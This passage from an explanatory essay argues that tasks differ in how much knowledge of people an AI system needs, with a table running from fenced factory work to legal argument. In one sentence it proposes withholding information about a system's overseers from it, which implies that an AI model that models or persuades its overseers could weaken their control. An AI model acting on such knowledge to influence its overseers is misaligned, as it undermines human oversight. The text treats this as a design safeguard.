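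A blind system could help with parts of such tasks. It could calculate how much pollution a given set of cars produces, while a person forecasts which cars people will drive. The result is only as good as that forecast. If a planner wrongly expects a policy to cut the number of cars by a fifth, the system can correctly calculate how much pollution that cut would avoid, but the policy's actual effect may be very different.

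### How much each task needs

The table ranks tasks by the deepest layer of a human model that they usually need. A task may not need all the layers above that one. Designing a drug, for instance, doesn't require knowing where anyone is standing.

| Task | Deepest layer needed | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory work | None, while everyone stays outside the fence | The robot crushes a technician who has gone inside |
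| Designing drugs | Bodies, as chemistry | Poisons look like good candidates |
| Moving off after a collision | Bodies, as locations | The car drags someone underneath it |
| Driving in traffic | Behaviour | The car fails to predict that someone will cross |
| Sharing physical work | Behaviour | The robot gets in its partner's way |
| Helping in a home | Minds | The robot removes a warning that someone relies on |
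| Choosing a treatment | Minds | The patient gets a treatment she doesn't want or won't take |
| Planning transit or policy | Minds | People respond in ways that defeat the plan |
| Arguing a case in court | Evaluators | The argument fails to address the judge's doubts |

Legal argument is the clearest case for the last layer, because its purpose is to convince the person judging it. A developer can't withhold all knowledge of evaluators from a system that writes legal briefs, but could still withhold information about the people who oversee the system.

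Driving is the hardest task to classify. The woman in San Francisco probably did not look towards the Nissan, because she was trying to get the oncoming drivers to let her through. A driver who noticed this could have inferred that she didn't know the Nissan was coming, which is a judgement about her beliefs. A car that slows down for anyone standing in the road would not need this judgement, but it would travel more slowly through a busy city. How much a driverless car needs to know about minds therefore depends partly on how much delay its passengers and the drivers behind it will accept.
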